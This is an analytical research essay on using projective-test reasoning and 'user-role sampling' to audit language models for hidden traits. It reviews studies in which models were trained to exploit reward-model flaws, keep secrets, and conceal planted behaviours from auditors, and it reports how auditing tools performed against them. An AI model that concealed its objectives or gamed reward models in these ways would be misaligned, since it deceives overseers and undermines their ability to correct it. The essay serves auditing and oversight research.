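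These averages may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. Lilienfeld and colleagues checked for this in studies that used projective tests to detect child sexual abuse. The average d was 0.51 for 19 published results and 0.24 for 43 unpublished ones. The gap may be different for other uses of the tests.

The Rorschach did better in a 2013 review by Joni Mihura and colleagues. *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?*, which is favourable to the test, reports that they rated 26 of the variables in Exner's system as excellent (a correlation of at least .33) or good (at least .21). The review partly changed the mind of a critic who had called for a moratorium on using the test in clinics and courts. *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion* quotes the critic as withdrawing that call only for four scores, known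 as the Cognitive Quartet, because they give valid information about cognitive ability.

Both sides therefore came to agree about scores for how people perceive and think, which had also received most of the earlier support. The evidence is weaker for judging a person's character from what they describe. One reviewer cited by Lilienfeld and colleagues found no well-demonstrated relation between the content of Rorschach answers and aggressive behaviour. A 1954 study of 29 delinquent boys found that those who told more aggressive stories behaved more aggressively, but two later studies did not replicate this result.

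This is a poor precedent for interpreting hostile simulated users, because their hostility is also part of the content. But content can be informative if the researcher chooses a scene that suits the trait. Kenneth Dodge and colleagues showed children videos in which one child ruins another's play materials, perhaps by accident. Children who thought it was deliberate were more likely to be aggressive in real life. A projective reading of simulated users needs this kind of link between what respondents expect of other people and how they behave themselves.

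### A trait the researcher already knows about

Personality tests are hard to validate partly because psychologists rarely know for certain what a person is like. They can compare a score with a diagnosis, a questionnaire or the opinions of friends, but any of these may be wrong.

This uncertainty makes it easy to explain away failures of the Thematic Apperception Test. If someone tells violent stories but behaves gently, a defender of the test can say that the person is aggressive underneath and afraid to show it, or only fantasises about aggression. If violent stories count as a success whether the person is violent or gentle, no result can count against the test.

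Researchers could make the same mistake with language models. If a model simulates hostile users, they could conclude that the trait carries over when its assistant is also hostile, and that post-training has hidden the assistant's hostility when it is polite. Before collecting data, they need to say which result would show their reading is wrong.

Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular trait, provide a better standard. The researcher knows what the training was meant to produce and can check whether a probe finds it. But the training may have produced something narrower than intended, so the researcher also has to verify the trait without using the probe.

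In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to make the assistant of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku do whatever it believed reward models score highly. A reward model scores answers during post-training, in place of human raters. The researchers wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They trained Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws.

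After this training, the model also exploited the other five flaws more often. When it read a news article about a new flaw, it sometimes exploited that one too, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this, even when people asked questions designed to expose it.

### What the simulated user revealed

Marks and colleagues then tested whether the simulated user would mention what the assistant had learned to hide. They wrote nine openings, most of them asking about the model's goals or odd behaviour, such as "What is your hidden goal?" The model continued each opening 100 times, for 500 tokens each time, writing both the assistant's answers and the user's later messages. They repeated the test with 30 ordinary chat questions, an empty prompt, and five unfinished passages about the assistant, such as one ending "The root cause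 of these behaviors is that".

| What the model continued | Who revealed the information | Samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about its goals or behaviour | Simulated user | 11 of 900 | 1.2% |
| Questions about its goals or behaviour | Assistant | 2 of 900 | 0.2% |
| Ordinary chat questions | Simulated user | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary chat questions | Assistant | 6 of 3,000 | 0.2% |
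| An empty prompt | No set speaker | 12 of 500 | 2.4% |
| Unfinished passages about the assistant | Narrator | 57 of 500 | 11.4% |

In the conversations about goals and behaviour, the simulated user revealed the information 11 times and the assistant twice. If the two were equally likely to reveal it, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The difference is probably real, though all 11 cases could have come from one or two of the nine openings.

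In successful conversations, the simulated user often kept pressing the assistant and sometimes brought up the hidden information before the assistant did. In one, the assistant denied having hidden goals. The simulated user accused it of hiding something, asked how it had become so good at that, and finally asked about the Oxford study on AI biases. The assistant then described the study, which a human auditor wouldn't have known to ask about.

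The results with ordinary questions matter most for judging the user role itself. With these questions, the simulated user revealed the information slightly less often than the assistant, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance. Writing as the user therefore gave no general access to what the assistant was hiding. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model inferred from the suspicious opening questions that it was portraying an interrogator, who, unlike a person asking for a recipe, would have a reason to raise the subject.

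The model revealed the information twice as often from an empty prompt as when simulating the user, although that difference could also be chance. Its rate when writing as the narrator was clearly higher. This suggests that the model revealed the information more readily because it was not writing as the assistant, and that the information had no special connection with the user.

But the comparison favours the narrator in two ways. The unfinished passages led into an explanation of the assistant's behaviour, so the narrator had to give one, while a simulated user could say anything. The narrator also had all 500 tokens, while the simulated user shared them with an assistant that usually writes more. If the user wrote only 100 of those tokens, a full 500 tokens of user text would have raised the rate from 1.2% to about 6%, assuming each 100 tokens had an equal and independent chance of containing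 the information.

The model also left out the markers that open the assistant's turns in about half of the conversations, so a reader would have to work out who was speaking from what was said.

A fairer experiment would have the model continue the same unfinished sentence, such as "The reason for the chocolate in these recipes is that", in a user turn, in an assistant turn and in plain text without role markers. The model would write the same number of tokens each time. Any difference in how often it mentioned reward models would then be due to the role.

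### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues came closer to this design. Their models kept three kinds of secret, and the researchers supplied the first words of a revealing sentence in the assistant's turn as well as in the user's. An auditor model then guessed the secret from the resulting text. Beforehand, the researchers checked that each model could use its secret. For example, they asked the models with a secret word to give a hint about any word, and the hints usually pointed to the secret one.

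The table shows the auditor's scores when researchers had asked for the secret directly. The scores for the secret word and the user's gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the coded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and GPT-4 rated the closest one's similarity to the real instruction from 0 to 100.

| Secret | Answer to the direct question only | With a started user turn | With a started assistant turn |
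|---|---|---|---|
| A single word | 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| A coded instruction | 13.4 | 96.8 | 95.9 |
| The user's gender | 50.5 | 97.7 | 95.5 |

Giving the model the start of a user turn scored above 90 for two of the three secrets, but giving it the start of an assistant turn did almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving the model a sentence to finish. The researchers also chose the best-performing wording separately for each role, so the small remaining differences may reflect the wording. In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers did not supply the simulated user's later messages, which may be one reason the rate was so low.

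**The coded instruction** was in the prompt, written in Base64, a standard code that represents text as letters and digits. The model had learned to follow such instructions without revealing what they said. The original model could already decode Base64 to some extent. The high score therefore shows only that the model would decode text in its prompt when it wrote as the user, not that user turns bring out something stored in its parameters.

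The secret word was "gold", "moon" or "flag", and the assistant had learned to give hints about it without ever saying it. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weak result to this training, which strongly suppressed the English word. The success rate improved notably when they asked for the word in another language. If they are right, training the assistant to avoid a word also stopped the simulated user from saying it.

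The score may also be low because the model was simulating its users accurately. In the training conversations that the researchers print, users guess words such as "diamond", "platinum" and "copper", and they are always wrong. The secret word never appears in the training data. A model that had learned how people play this game would therefore predict another wrong guess. To test this explanation, a researcher could add training conversations in which users guess other secret words correctly, then check whether the simulated user names the model's own secret word more often.

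**The user's gender** is the most relevant secret for studying implicit expectations. The researchers trained one model on answers that assumed the user was a woman and another on answers that assumed a man. The first recommended 18 mg of iron a day, for example, and the second 8 mg. Both learned to deny knowing the user's gender. In the test, the assistant said it couldn't guess, and the researchers supplied the start of the user's reply, "For your information, I am:".

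The 97.7% score is an average over the two models. If both had always written "a woman", the average would have been 50%, so a fixed habit of the original model can't explain the score. The simulated user's answer depended on what each model was trained to assume about its users. This is good evidence that a user turn can show an assumption about users that the assistant denies making.

This is a favourable case, though, because gender had only two possible values and all the added training answers in which it mattered assumed the same one. Cywiński and colleagues point out that the secrets they planted were simple, that a longer conversation might have uncovered them anyway, and that each came from a single round of fine-tuning. A secret acquired over several stages of training may be spread more widely through a model's parameters and be harder to find. Marks and colleagues have a similar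 concern about their own test, because their training documents stated the hidden information outright.

### A fact, a disposition or an expectation

The sycophantic model shows how much these things can differ. It had learned that a fictional Oxford study had found flaws in reward models, and it was disposed to exploit those flaws when it answered as the assistant. It may also have had expectations about how users would react to its odd answers. The 1.2% figure measures only how often the simulated user revealed the fact about the study.

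The disposition might not show in the simulated user's character. Reward models score the assistant's answers, so a model that tries to get high scores from them has no obvious reason to do so when it writes the user's messages. Even if it puts chocolate in every recipe it gives, its simulated users may ask for ordinary recipes. Someone who studied only the character of those users would then miss a strong disposition in the assistant.

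The simulated user who accused the assistant of hiding something is weak evidence that the model expects people to distrust it, because the conversation had opened with a question about hidden goals and most models would probably continue it with a suspicious user. To test for that expectation, a researcher would have to give the same openings to the original Claude 3.5 Haiku and compare how often each model's simulated users became suspicious.

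These inferences also need different amounts of evidence. A single mention of the Oxford study is informative because the researchers invented the study, so other models would almost never mention it by chance. But every model will probably simulate a hostile user eventually, so one such user shows very little. Dispositions and expectations appear as differences in rates, so detecting them requires control models and many samples.

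### Rare signs and false alarms

A rate of 1.2% can still be useful because sampling many conversations takes little compute. If each conversation independently has a 1.2% chance of revealing the information, the chance of at least one success in 100 conversations is 1 − 0.988^100, or about 70%. The estimated rate rests on only 11 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, which would put the chance between about 50% and 89%. At the 0.1% rate for ordinary questions, the chance would be less than 10%.

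The calculation also depends on using a mixture of openings. If all 11 cases came from one of the nine openings, that opening would have a rate of 11% and the others a rate of zero. An auditor who used one randomly chosen opening 100 times would then have only about a one in nine chance of finding anything, while an auditor who used each opening about 11 times would still have a chance of roughly 70%.

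Finding a sign in most models that have a trait doesn't mean that most models with the sign have the trait. Suppose that 1% of the models a laboratory tests have a hidden trait. An auditor takes 100 conversations from each model and raises an alarm if any contains the sign. This detects 70% of the models with the trait, but also raises a false alarm for 5% of those without it. The share of alarms that are true is

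(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.007 / 0.0565,

or about one in eight. Among 10,000 models, there would be 70 true alarms and 495 false ones.

If half the models had the trait, 93% of the same test's alarms would be true. Lilienfeld and colleagues note that researchers usually validate a test on samples in which about half the cases have the condition. This makes the test look much more useful than it will be in practice, where the condition is usually rarer.

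Sampling more conversations can make a false alarm more likely. A 5% chance of at least one false alarm across 100 conversations means a chance of about 1 in 2,000 in each one. The table shows the effect of sampling 500 conversations instead, and of requiring three signs before raising an alarm.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Models with the trait that it flags | Models without it that it flags | Share of alarms that are true |
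|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 sign in 100 conversations | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| At least 1 sign in 500 conversations | More than 99% | 23% | 4% |
| At least 3 signs in 500 conversations | 94% | 0.2% | 80% |

Waiting for several signs works only if false signs occur independently and by chance. If something other than the trait makes a model prone to producing the sign, the sign will keep appearing. For example, a newer model may have been pre-trained on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and its simulated users might mention the Oxford study because it is now part of a well-known experiment. Taking more samples from that model would not remove the false alarm.

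The 5% and 1% in this example are assumptions. An auditor could estimate the false alarm rate by running the same openings on many models without the trait. Testing even one such model would reveal a common source of error, but it wouldn't show whether the rate is 1% or 5%. The share of ordinary models with hidden traits is harder to estimate, because researchers choose how many test models have planted traits.

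Dispositions and expectations are harder to screen for than facts. A fictional study appears almost exclusively in the output of models trained on it, but models with very different assistants can all produce hostile users. An auditor would have to set a threshold, such as 15% hostile turns. If the rates for ordinary models are normally distributed with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3 points, about 1 in 740 of these models will exceed the threshold. If the standard deviation is really 5 points, about 1 in 28 will.

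### The correlation that matters most

Neither experiment tested the central claim of a projective reading, that the character of a model's simulated users is related to the model's behaviour as an assistant. The collaborative training described earlier comes closer because it changed both the assistant and its simulated users, but that work measured how often the users reacted to an answer, not what they were like.

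The most direct study would take many models and measure two rates in each, such as the share of simulated users who are impatient and the share of the assistant's answers that are impatient with real users. The researcher would then calculate the correlation across models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

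models, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For the Rorschach's average of .30, that is about 85 models. If each measure has a reliability of .80, the expected correlation falls to .24 and the number rises to about 134. It would be hard to find that many models that don't share much of their training.

Planted traits make a smaller study possible. A researcher could train versions of one network's assistant that range from very patient to very impatient, while keeping the user messages in the training data the same. If simulated users became steadily more impatient as the assistant did, training the assistant would be the likely cause. Because the researcher can make the differences between versions large, the correlation may be much stronger than among ordinary models. Detecting a true correlation of .50 takes only about 29 versions. The researcher would then have to repeat the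 experiment with networks from other developers to learn whether the result holds for them.

The study should also measure traits that the training was not meant to change. If making the assistant more impatient also makes its simulated users ruder, more formal and worse at spelling, the training has disturbed the user turns in a general way. Impatient users would then be poor evidence of an impatient assistant in particular. The result would be more convincing if training for a single trait, such as impatience or formality, changed only that trait in the users.

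Researchers outside the current group would also need to run the test. Samuel Marks led the sycophancy experiment and co-supervised the work of Cywiński and colleagues, so even the evidence that simulated users reveal planted facts doesn't yet meet the condition that it come from independent groups.

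## What the probe adds to direct questions and observed behaviour

User-role sampling is useful only if it improves on simpler sources of evidence. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant is impatient can ask it or read a few hundred of its answers. The probe might therefore not be worth the effort, even if several independent groups found that models with impatient assistants also simulate impatient users.

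Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. Lilienfeld and colleagues, who cite Paul Meehl (1959) and Lee Sechrest (1963) for the idea, stress that it depends on what the examiner already knows.

The usual measure is the gain in explained variance, the share of the differences in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. Let r_1 be the correlation between the existing test and the outcome, r_2 the correlation between the new test and the outcome, and r_12 the correlation between the two tests. The existing test explains r_1² of the variance, and adding the new one raises this by

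gain = (r_2 − r_1 × r_12)² / (1 − r_12²).

If the new test measured only part of what the old test measures, its correlation with the outcome would be r_1 × r_12.

For example, suppose a questionnaire correlates .40 with an outcome, which explains 16% of the variance, and a projective score correlates .20 with the same outcome. If the two tests correlate .10 with each other, adding the projective score explains another 2.6 percentage points. If they correlate .50, the gain is zero, although the projective score would still predict the outcome on its own. If they correlate .70, the gain is 1.3 points, but only because the best prediction gives the projective score a negative weight, the reverse of how an interpreter would read it.

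### Inkblots and stories beside questionnaires

In a 1995 survey cited by Lilienfeld and colleagues, 82% of clinical psychologists gave the Rorschach at least occasionally and 43% gave it frequently or always. Giving, scoring and interpreting it takes long training and a lot of time. A questionnaire such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), in which people mark statements about themselves as true or false, takes much less of both. Defenders of the Rorschach have argued that it is worth the extra time and training because it reveals conflicts and impulses that people can't or won't report.

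Lilienfeld and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, projective test scores have not consistently added to other psychometric data. Some of those scores could still be valid. For example, a Rorschach score of average validity might correlate .30 with an outcome, while a questionnaire correlates .50 with the same outcome and .40 with the Rorschach score. The Rorschach score would then explain 9% of the variance by itself, but would add only 1.2 percentage points to what the questionnaire explains.

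There is a better case that the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) adds to direct questions, at least for the need for achievement. Questionnaires measure how much people say they want to succeed, while the TAT measures how often striving for success appears in the stories they tell. William Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis found that the two kinds of measure correlated only .088 on average, across 36 correlations. With so little overlap, almost anything the stories predict would add to what the questionnaires predict.

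Achievement scores from stories correlate about .22 with outcomes such as career success, so they explain 4.8% of the variance. If a questionnaire correlated .20 with the same outcomes, the story scores would still explain another 4.1 percentage points. But Lilienfeld and colleagues found little evidence that achievement stories add anything to an intelligence test. If intelligence correlated .50 with success and .30 with the story scores, the story scores would add only about half a percentage point.

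### Two motives or a weak test?

In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that stories and questionnaires disagree because stories reflect implicit motives, which people may not be aware of, while questionnaires reflect the motives people attribute to themselves.

Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, used this distinction to defend the test against Lilienfeld and colleagues. A 1995 study by Woike linked implicit motives to memories of emotional experiences, and self-reported motives to memories of routine events that fitted people's self-descriptions. Woike and McAdams also list behaviour that story scores predict. For example, people high in the need for power are more likely to hold elected office and get into arguments, and people high in the need for intimacy have more friendly conversations.

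The memory study is the more relevant evidence. A list of outcomes that stories predict can't show that stories add anything to questionnaires, which might predict the same outcomes. If each measure predicts something the other doesn't, they probably measure different things.

In a reply printed with the letter, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb said there was promising but incomplete evidence that stories about power and affiliation add to what questionnaires show. They pointed out that Spangler's average correlations with real achievement were only .19 and .22, and that some findings had been hard to replicate. They also argued that anyone who proposes a new predictor must show that it improves prediction in several large samples and for several outcomes. In 2003 another defender published a longer critique of their review, arguing that the evidence for the Rorschach and the TAT looks stronger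 after correcting the review's errors and omissions.

Researchers also disagree about how separate the two motives are. Thrash and Elliot (2002) questioned the emphasis on independence, partly because Spangler's average correlation, though small, was statistically significant. In another study, 428 people wrote stories about six pictures, and their scores showed no significant overlap with questionnaire measures of motivation. The two results are compatible, because a correlation below about .095 would not be significant in a sample of 428.

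The low reliability of the story scores explains only part of their disagreement with the questionnaire. With a reliability of .35 for the stories and .80 for the questionnaire, an observed correlation of .088 implies a true one of about .17, which is still low. However, a low correlation between two tests is not evidence for either, because a test that produced random numbers would also be unrelated to every questionnaire. The argument for two motives therefore depends on the story scores predicting behaviour.

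The same reasoning applies when the users a model simulates don't match its description of itself. A model might describe its assistant as patient and yet write impatient users. The user turns may reflect something about the assistant that the self-description leaves out, or they may have nothing to do with the assistant. Telling which is true requires observing how the assistant behaves with real users.

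### An auditor with and without the probe

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours described earlier, provides the most direct evidence on what user-role sampling adds. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, one model learned not to confess the behaviour by imitating answers that didn't reveal it. The other learned this through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises examples of confessions.

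Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model it was examining and write system prompts for it. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this basic configuration and twelve others that each added a tool. In each configuration, the investigator examined every model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs. A run succeeded if one of the investigator's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

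Three of the tools came in two forms. The investigator either wrote each prompt itself or had a helper model write 20 or 100 at a time. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| What the investigator could use | Investigator wrote the prompts | Helper wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5 | Not tested |
| Supplying the first words of the assistant's answer | 34.5–35.0 | 51.6 |
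| User-role sampling | 34.5–35.0 | 53.2 |
| Continuing plain text with no role markers | 34.5–35.0 | 58.0 |

Without the helper, user-role sampling added nothing to ordinary conversation, but with it the success rate rose by 17.7 points, far more than chance would explain. Much of the gain probably comes from trying many varied prompts rather than from the user role itself, because the two other tools also improved greatly with the helper.

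The experiment can't settle this because the helper never wrote 100 ordinary questions for the assistant to answer in its own words. The closest substitute is the tool that supplied the assistant's first words, and user-role sampling beat it by only 1.6 points. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points even if we treat every run as independent. Plain text beat user-role sampling by 4.8 points, about twice the standard error. But runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger and we can't be sure how the three tools rank.

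The results without the helper may understate what the simple tools can do. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues also report in their account of the benchmark that investigators underused user-role sampling and often tried a tool only five to ten times before returning to conversation. If 5% of user turns contained a clue, eight samples would have a 34% chance of including one, and 100 samples would have a chance of over 99%.

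More information could also make the investigator worse. It succeeded in 30.9% of runs with summaries of conversations from a standard set of test scenarios, but in only 22.3% with a tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In the formula for explained variance, a useless test does no harm because its best weight is zero, but an investigator has to judge how much weight to give each clue, so a useless one can mislead it.

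### Which hidden behaviours the user turns revealed

User-role sampling succeeded most clearly with the model that was kind to Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely discovered this kindness through conversation alone, and none of the tools that operated on the model's internals helped. With user-role sampling and the helper, the investigator discovered it in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on conversations. Both versions had learned to conceal it by imitation.

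When the model wrote user turns, it often produced people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator claimed various affiliations in ordinary conversation and compared the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the user turns revealed the model's training distribution. These turns were probably closer to remembered training prompts than to a judgement about who the model's users are. An auditor can use the clue in either case, but it isn't evidence that the simulated users share the assistant's traits.

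This case suggests that the user role is most likely to help when the hidden behaviour depends on a fact about the user, as it did here, because a user's message is a natural place for the clue to appear. An investigator could have talked to the assistant for a long time without happening to mention Anthropic. User turns seem less promising for a behaviour such as writing code that passes only the specified tests, because the evidence is in the assistant's work.

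The gains also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. For the three tools with a helper, the gains were concentrated in the models trained on documents. On these models, plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs when they had learned concealment by imitation, and 82.6% when they had learned it through KTO. These models had learned about their behaviour from plain text, and this match in format may partly explain why plain-text continuation outperformed user-role sampling overall.

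On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a model would accidentally acquire an unwanted disposition. If training on conversations is the closer match, the probe may add very little once a model has learned to conceal the behaviour well.

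A mistake in the training data for the first set of KTO models could have distorted the results for user-role sampling in particular. In about 11% of the training pairs, the preferred text was a user's message rather than an assistant's answer. The affected models often finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. This report uses the corrected figures. In the worst affected model, the share of answers followed by an invented user reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the team judged the remaining cases to be false alarms.

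Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. All 56 Llama models showed theirs more strongly than the original model did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to have the same behaviours, starting from the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. The smaller models may have learned the behaviours less well, but a failed audit is still hard to interpret without separately checking that the model shows the behaviour.

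Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator only one extra tool at a time, so their results can't show what user-role sampling adds to plain-text continuation. If every run that succeeded with user turns would also have succeeded with plain text, offering both tools would leave the success rate at 58.0%. If the two tools reveal different behaviours, the rate could be much higher. It could also fall, because some tools distracted the investigator.

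### Projective tests for assigned characters

*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared projective tests directly with questionnaires. The subjects were characters that a language model played from written profiles. Fifteen were anime characters, whose personality types the researchers took from an online database. Another fifteen were fictional people seeking counselling, with known levels of depression and suicide risk.

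The researchers made new test material because the old tests may be in models' training data. When they showed Google's Gemini a traditional TAT picture, it identified the test, gave a card number and described common interpretations. Each character instead told stories about eight newly generated pictures, described ten new inkblots and completed 20 sentences. A second model scored the responses and then estimated the character's traits or risk level. Wang and colleagues had three different models score the same responses.

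To test whether the characters tried to look good, they repeated each test with two other prompts. One described a job interview and invited the character to show its best self. The other described a confidential counselling room and asked for honesty. If n_↑ scores rise compared with the neutral version and n_↓ fall, the directional consistency ratio is

DCR = max(n_↑, n_↓) / (n_↑ + n_↓).

A ratio of 1 means that every change went the same way, and .5 means that rises and falls were equally common. On the suicide questionnaire, the ratio was .71 for the job interview and .88 for counselling, and most changes were towards lower risk. The projective ratios for the two kinds of risk were mostly between .50 and .62, but two were higher, at .78 and .82.

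Wang and colleagues conclude that the projective tests resist the pressure to give desirable answers, but a low ratio doesn't mean that the scores stayed the same. Agreement between the neutral and altered versions, measured by a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was between .67 and .79 for the suicide and depression questionnaires. For the projective tests it was between −.42 and .05, no better than chance. The projective scores therefore changed a great deal but mostly without a consistent direction, as random scores would.

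The sample is also too small for the ratio to mean much. The projective tests gave a single risk level per character, so at most 15 scores could change. Even if ten scores changed at random, the ratio would average about .62.

The drift in questionnaire answers may not have been an attempt to look good, either. The job interview encouraged characters to hide distress and the counselling prompt encouraged them to disclose it, yet their reported suicide risk fell more consistently under the counselling prompt. Perhaps the word "confidential" had little effect and the model associates counselling with getting better.

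The next table shows how well each method recovered the characters' labels. The Big Five are five broad personality traits, each with five levels here. A Myers-Briggs type has four letters, with two options for each.

| Method | Big Five levels correct | Myers-Briggs letters wrong, out of 4 | Depression level correct | Suicide-risk level correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 37% | 0.73 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
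| Projective, scored by Qwen3-8B | 33% | 1.20 | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Projective, scored by Phi-4-mini | 24% | 2.20 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Projective, scored by Intern-S1-mini | 29% | 1.67 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Random guessing, on average | 20% | 2.00 | 3.75 of 15 | 3.75 of 15 |

Questionnaires did better on personality, slightly for the Big Five and more clearly for the Myers-Briggs letters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the questions and the written profiles. They consider the projective tests better for depression and suicide risk. But with four risk levels, random guessing would get at least six of 15 right about 15% of the time. The three scoring models also scored the same responses but got six, four and one of the suicide-risk levels right, so the choice of scorer mattered more than the choice between a projective test and a questionnaire.

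In a more favourable result, the depression level that Qwen3-8B estimated from the projective test changed by an average of 0.80 on a 0-to-3 scale after a long counselling conversation, while the questionnaire's changed by 0.08. The other two scoring models' estimates barely changed, so this sensitivity also depends on the scorer. Wang and colleagues didn't combine the questionnaire with the projective scores, so their study doesn't show whether either adds information to the other.

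### Why a recovered character isn't a disposition

Even perfect scores in this experiment would not show that a projective test measures a model's own dispositions. The model reads a profile of a depressed person and writes a gloomy story, from which the scorer infers the depression already described in the prompt.

The gloom in a story can come from the character, the model or the particular combination of the two, as with people's ratings of one another. *GenPT* tries to recover the character's contribution. A disposition of the model would appear in the model's contribution, for example if one model made every character gloomier than other models did. A researcher who wants to identify the characters would treat that tendency as an error to remove.

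Measuring it would require several models to play the same characters. If one model's cheerful and depressed characters were both gloomier than average, that model would have a tendency that the profiles couldn't explain. The researcher would then have to check whether its assistant is also gloomy in ordinary use, and whether a questionnaire given to the assistant would have revealed this.

### Stories that models tell as themselves

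Two studies gave the TAT to models without assigning a character. The larger, *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026), had 15 models tell stories about seven of the original pictures. Each model wrote 63 stories, three per picture for each of three wordings of the instructions. Four models then scored the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, using a system developed for people. These four models' ratings correlated .60 to .68 with experts' ratings on a set of sample stories.

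The stories scored highest for coherent characters and for understanding why people act as they do, averaging 6.23 to 6.36. Scores for handling aggression, self-esteem and moral concern averaged 4.92 to 5.54. Dzega and colleagues suggest that post-training may lead models to avoid hostile material, but acknowledge that the models may be less able to portray it. The pictures also affect the scores, which were lowest for stories about a lone silhouette at a window and a figure on the floor beside a gun. People also tell darker stories about these two pictures.

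Newer and larger models generally scored higher, from 5.1 for a Llama 3.2 model to 6.7 for GPT-5. This difference seems to reflect writing skill at least as much as personality. In people, two of the eight dimensions are related to intelligence, and achievement stories added little once intelligence was taken into account. For models, the equivalent of an intelligence score would be a score on an ordinary test of ability. GPT-5 was also one of the four scorers, all of which scored their own stories as well as those of the other models.

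*AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) tested GPT-4o and QvQ-72B with 30 pictures. Most of the two models' scores were between 3 and 5 on the same 1-to-7 scales, well below those of even the weakest models in the other study. The difference could come from the pictures, the models or the automatic scorers, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be compared. Neither study tested whether the stories predict how a model behaves when it answers users, or compared them with an easier way of predicting it.

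### The cheaper sources

**Asking the model** takes a few questions and no special access. AuditBench shows that it can work surprisingly well on models that haven't been trained to conceal their behaviour. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of the prompts meant to elicit confessions, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. Some of those prompts supplied the first words of a confession, so plain questions would probably have done worse. KTO training to conceal the behaviour reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, although these figures predate a correction to the KTO data.

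User-role sampling adds more when a model has learned to hide something. The gender experiment by Cywiński and colleagues is the best example, because the simulated user stated the gender that the assistant denied assuming. When nobody has trained a model to conceal an expectation, a researcher should first ask the assistant to predict how users would respond, for instance how many of 100 people would reply angrily to a particular refusal. If those estimates closely matched the sampled rates across many refusals, the sampling would add little. If they differed, the researcher could test which better predicts how the assistant treats its users.

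**Watching the assistant** is harder to improve on, because the assistant's behaviour is usually what the researcher wants to predict. In AuditBench, ordinary conversation reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. If a sample of the assistant's answers correlated .90 with its later behaviour, the sample would explain 81% of the variance, and any other source could add at most 19 percentage points. The simulated users could still help when the assistant behaves badly in only a few conversations, by suggesting which ones to try.

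A study would need about 250 models for an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 2.6 points in this section's first example. Planting traits in the models could reduce that number, but the researcher would still have to check whether the assistant's answers and the user turns together predict new behaviour better than the answers alone.

**Text outside any role** is the closest alternative to user-role sampling, since it also avoids the assistant's turn and uses similar resources. It did slightly better than user-role sampling in AuditBench, and in the sycophancy experiment by Marks and colleagues the narrator revealed the hidden information far more often than the simulated user did. A fair comparison would give an investigator the same number of prompts and tokens for each method alone and for an even mix of the two. If the mix found behaviours that plain text alone missed, the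 user role would be adding something. This is plausible for behaviours that depend on who is asking, because Anthropic researchers appear in the simulated users' messages.
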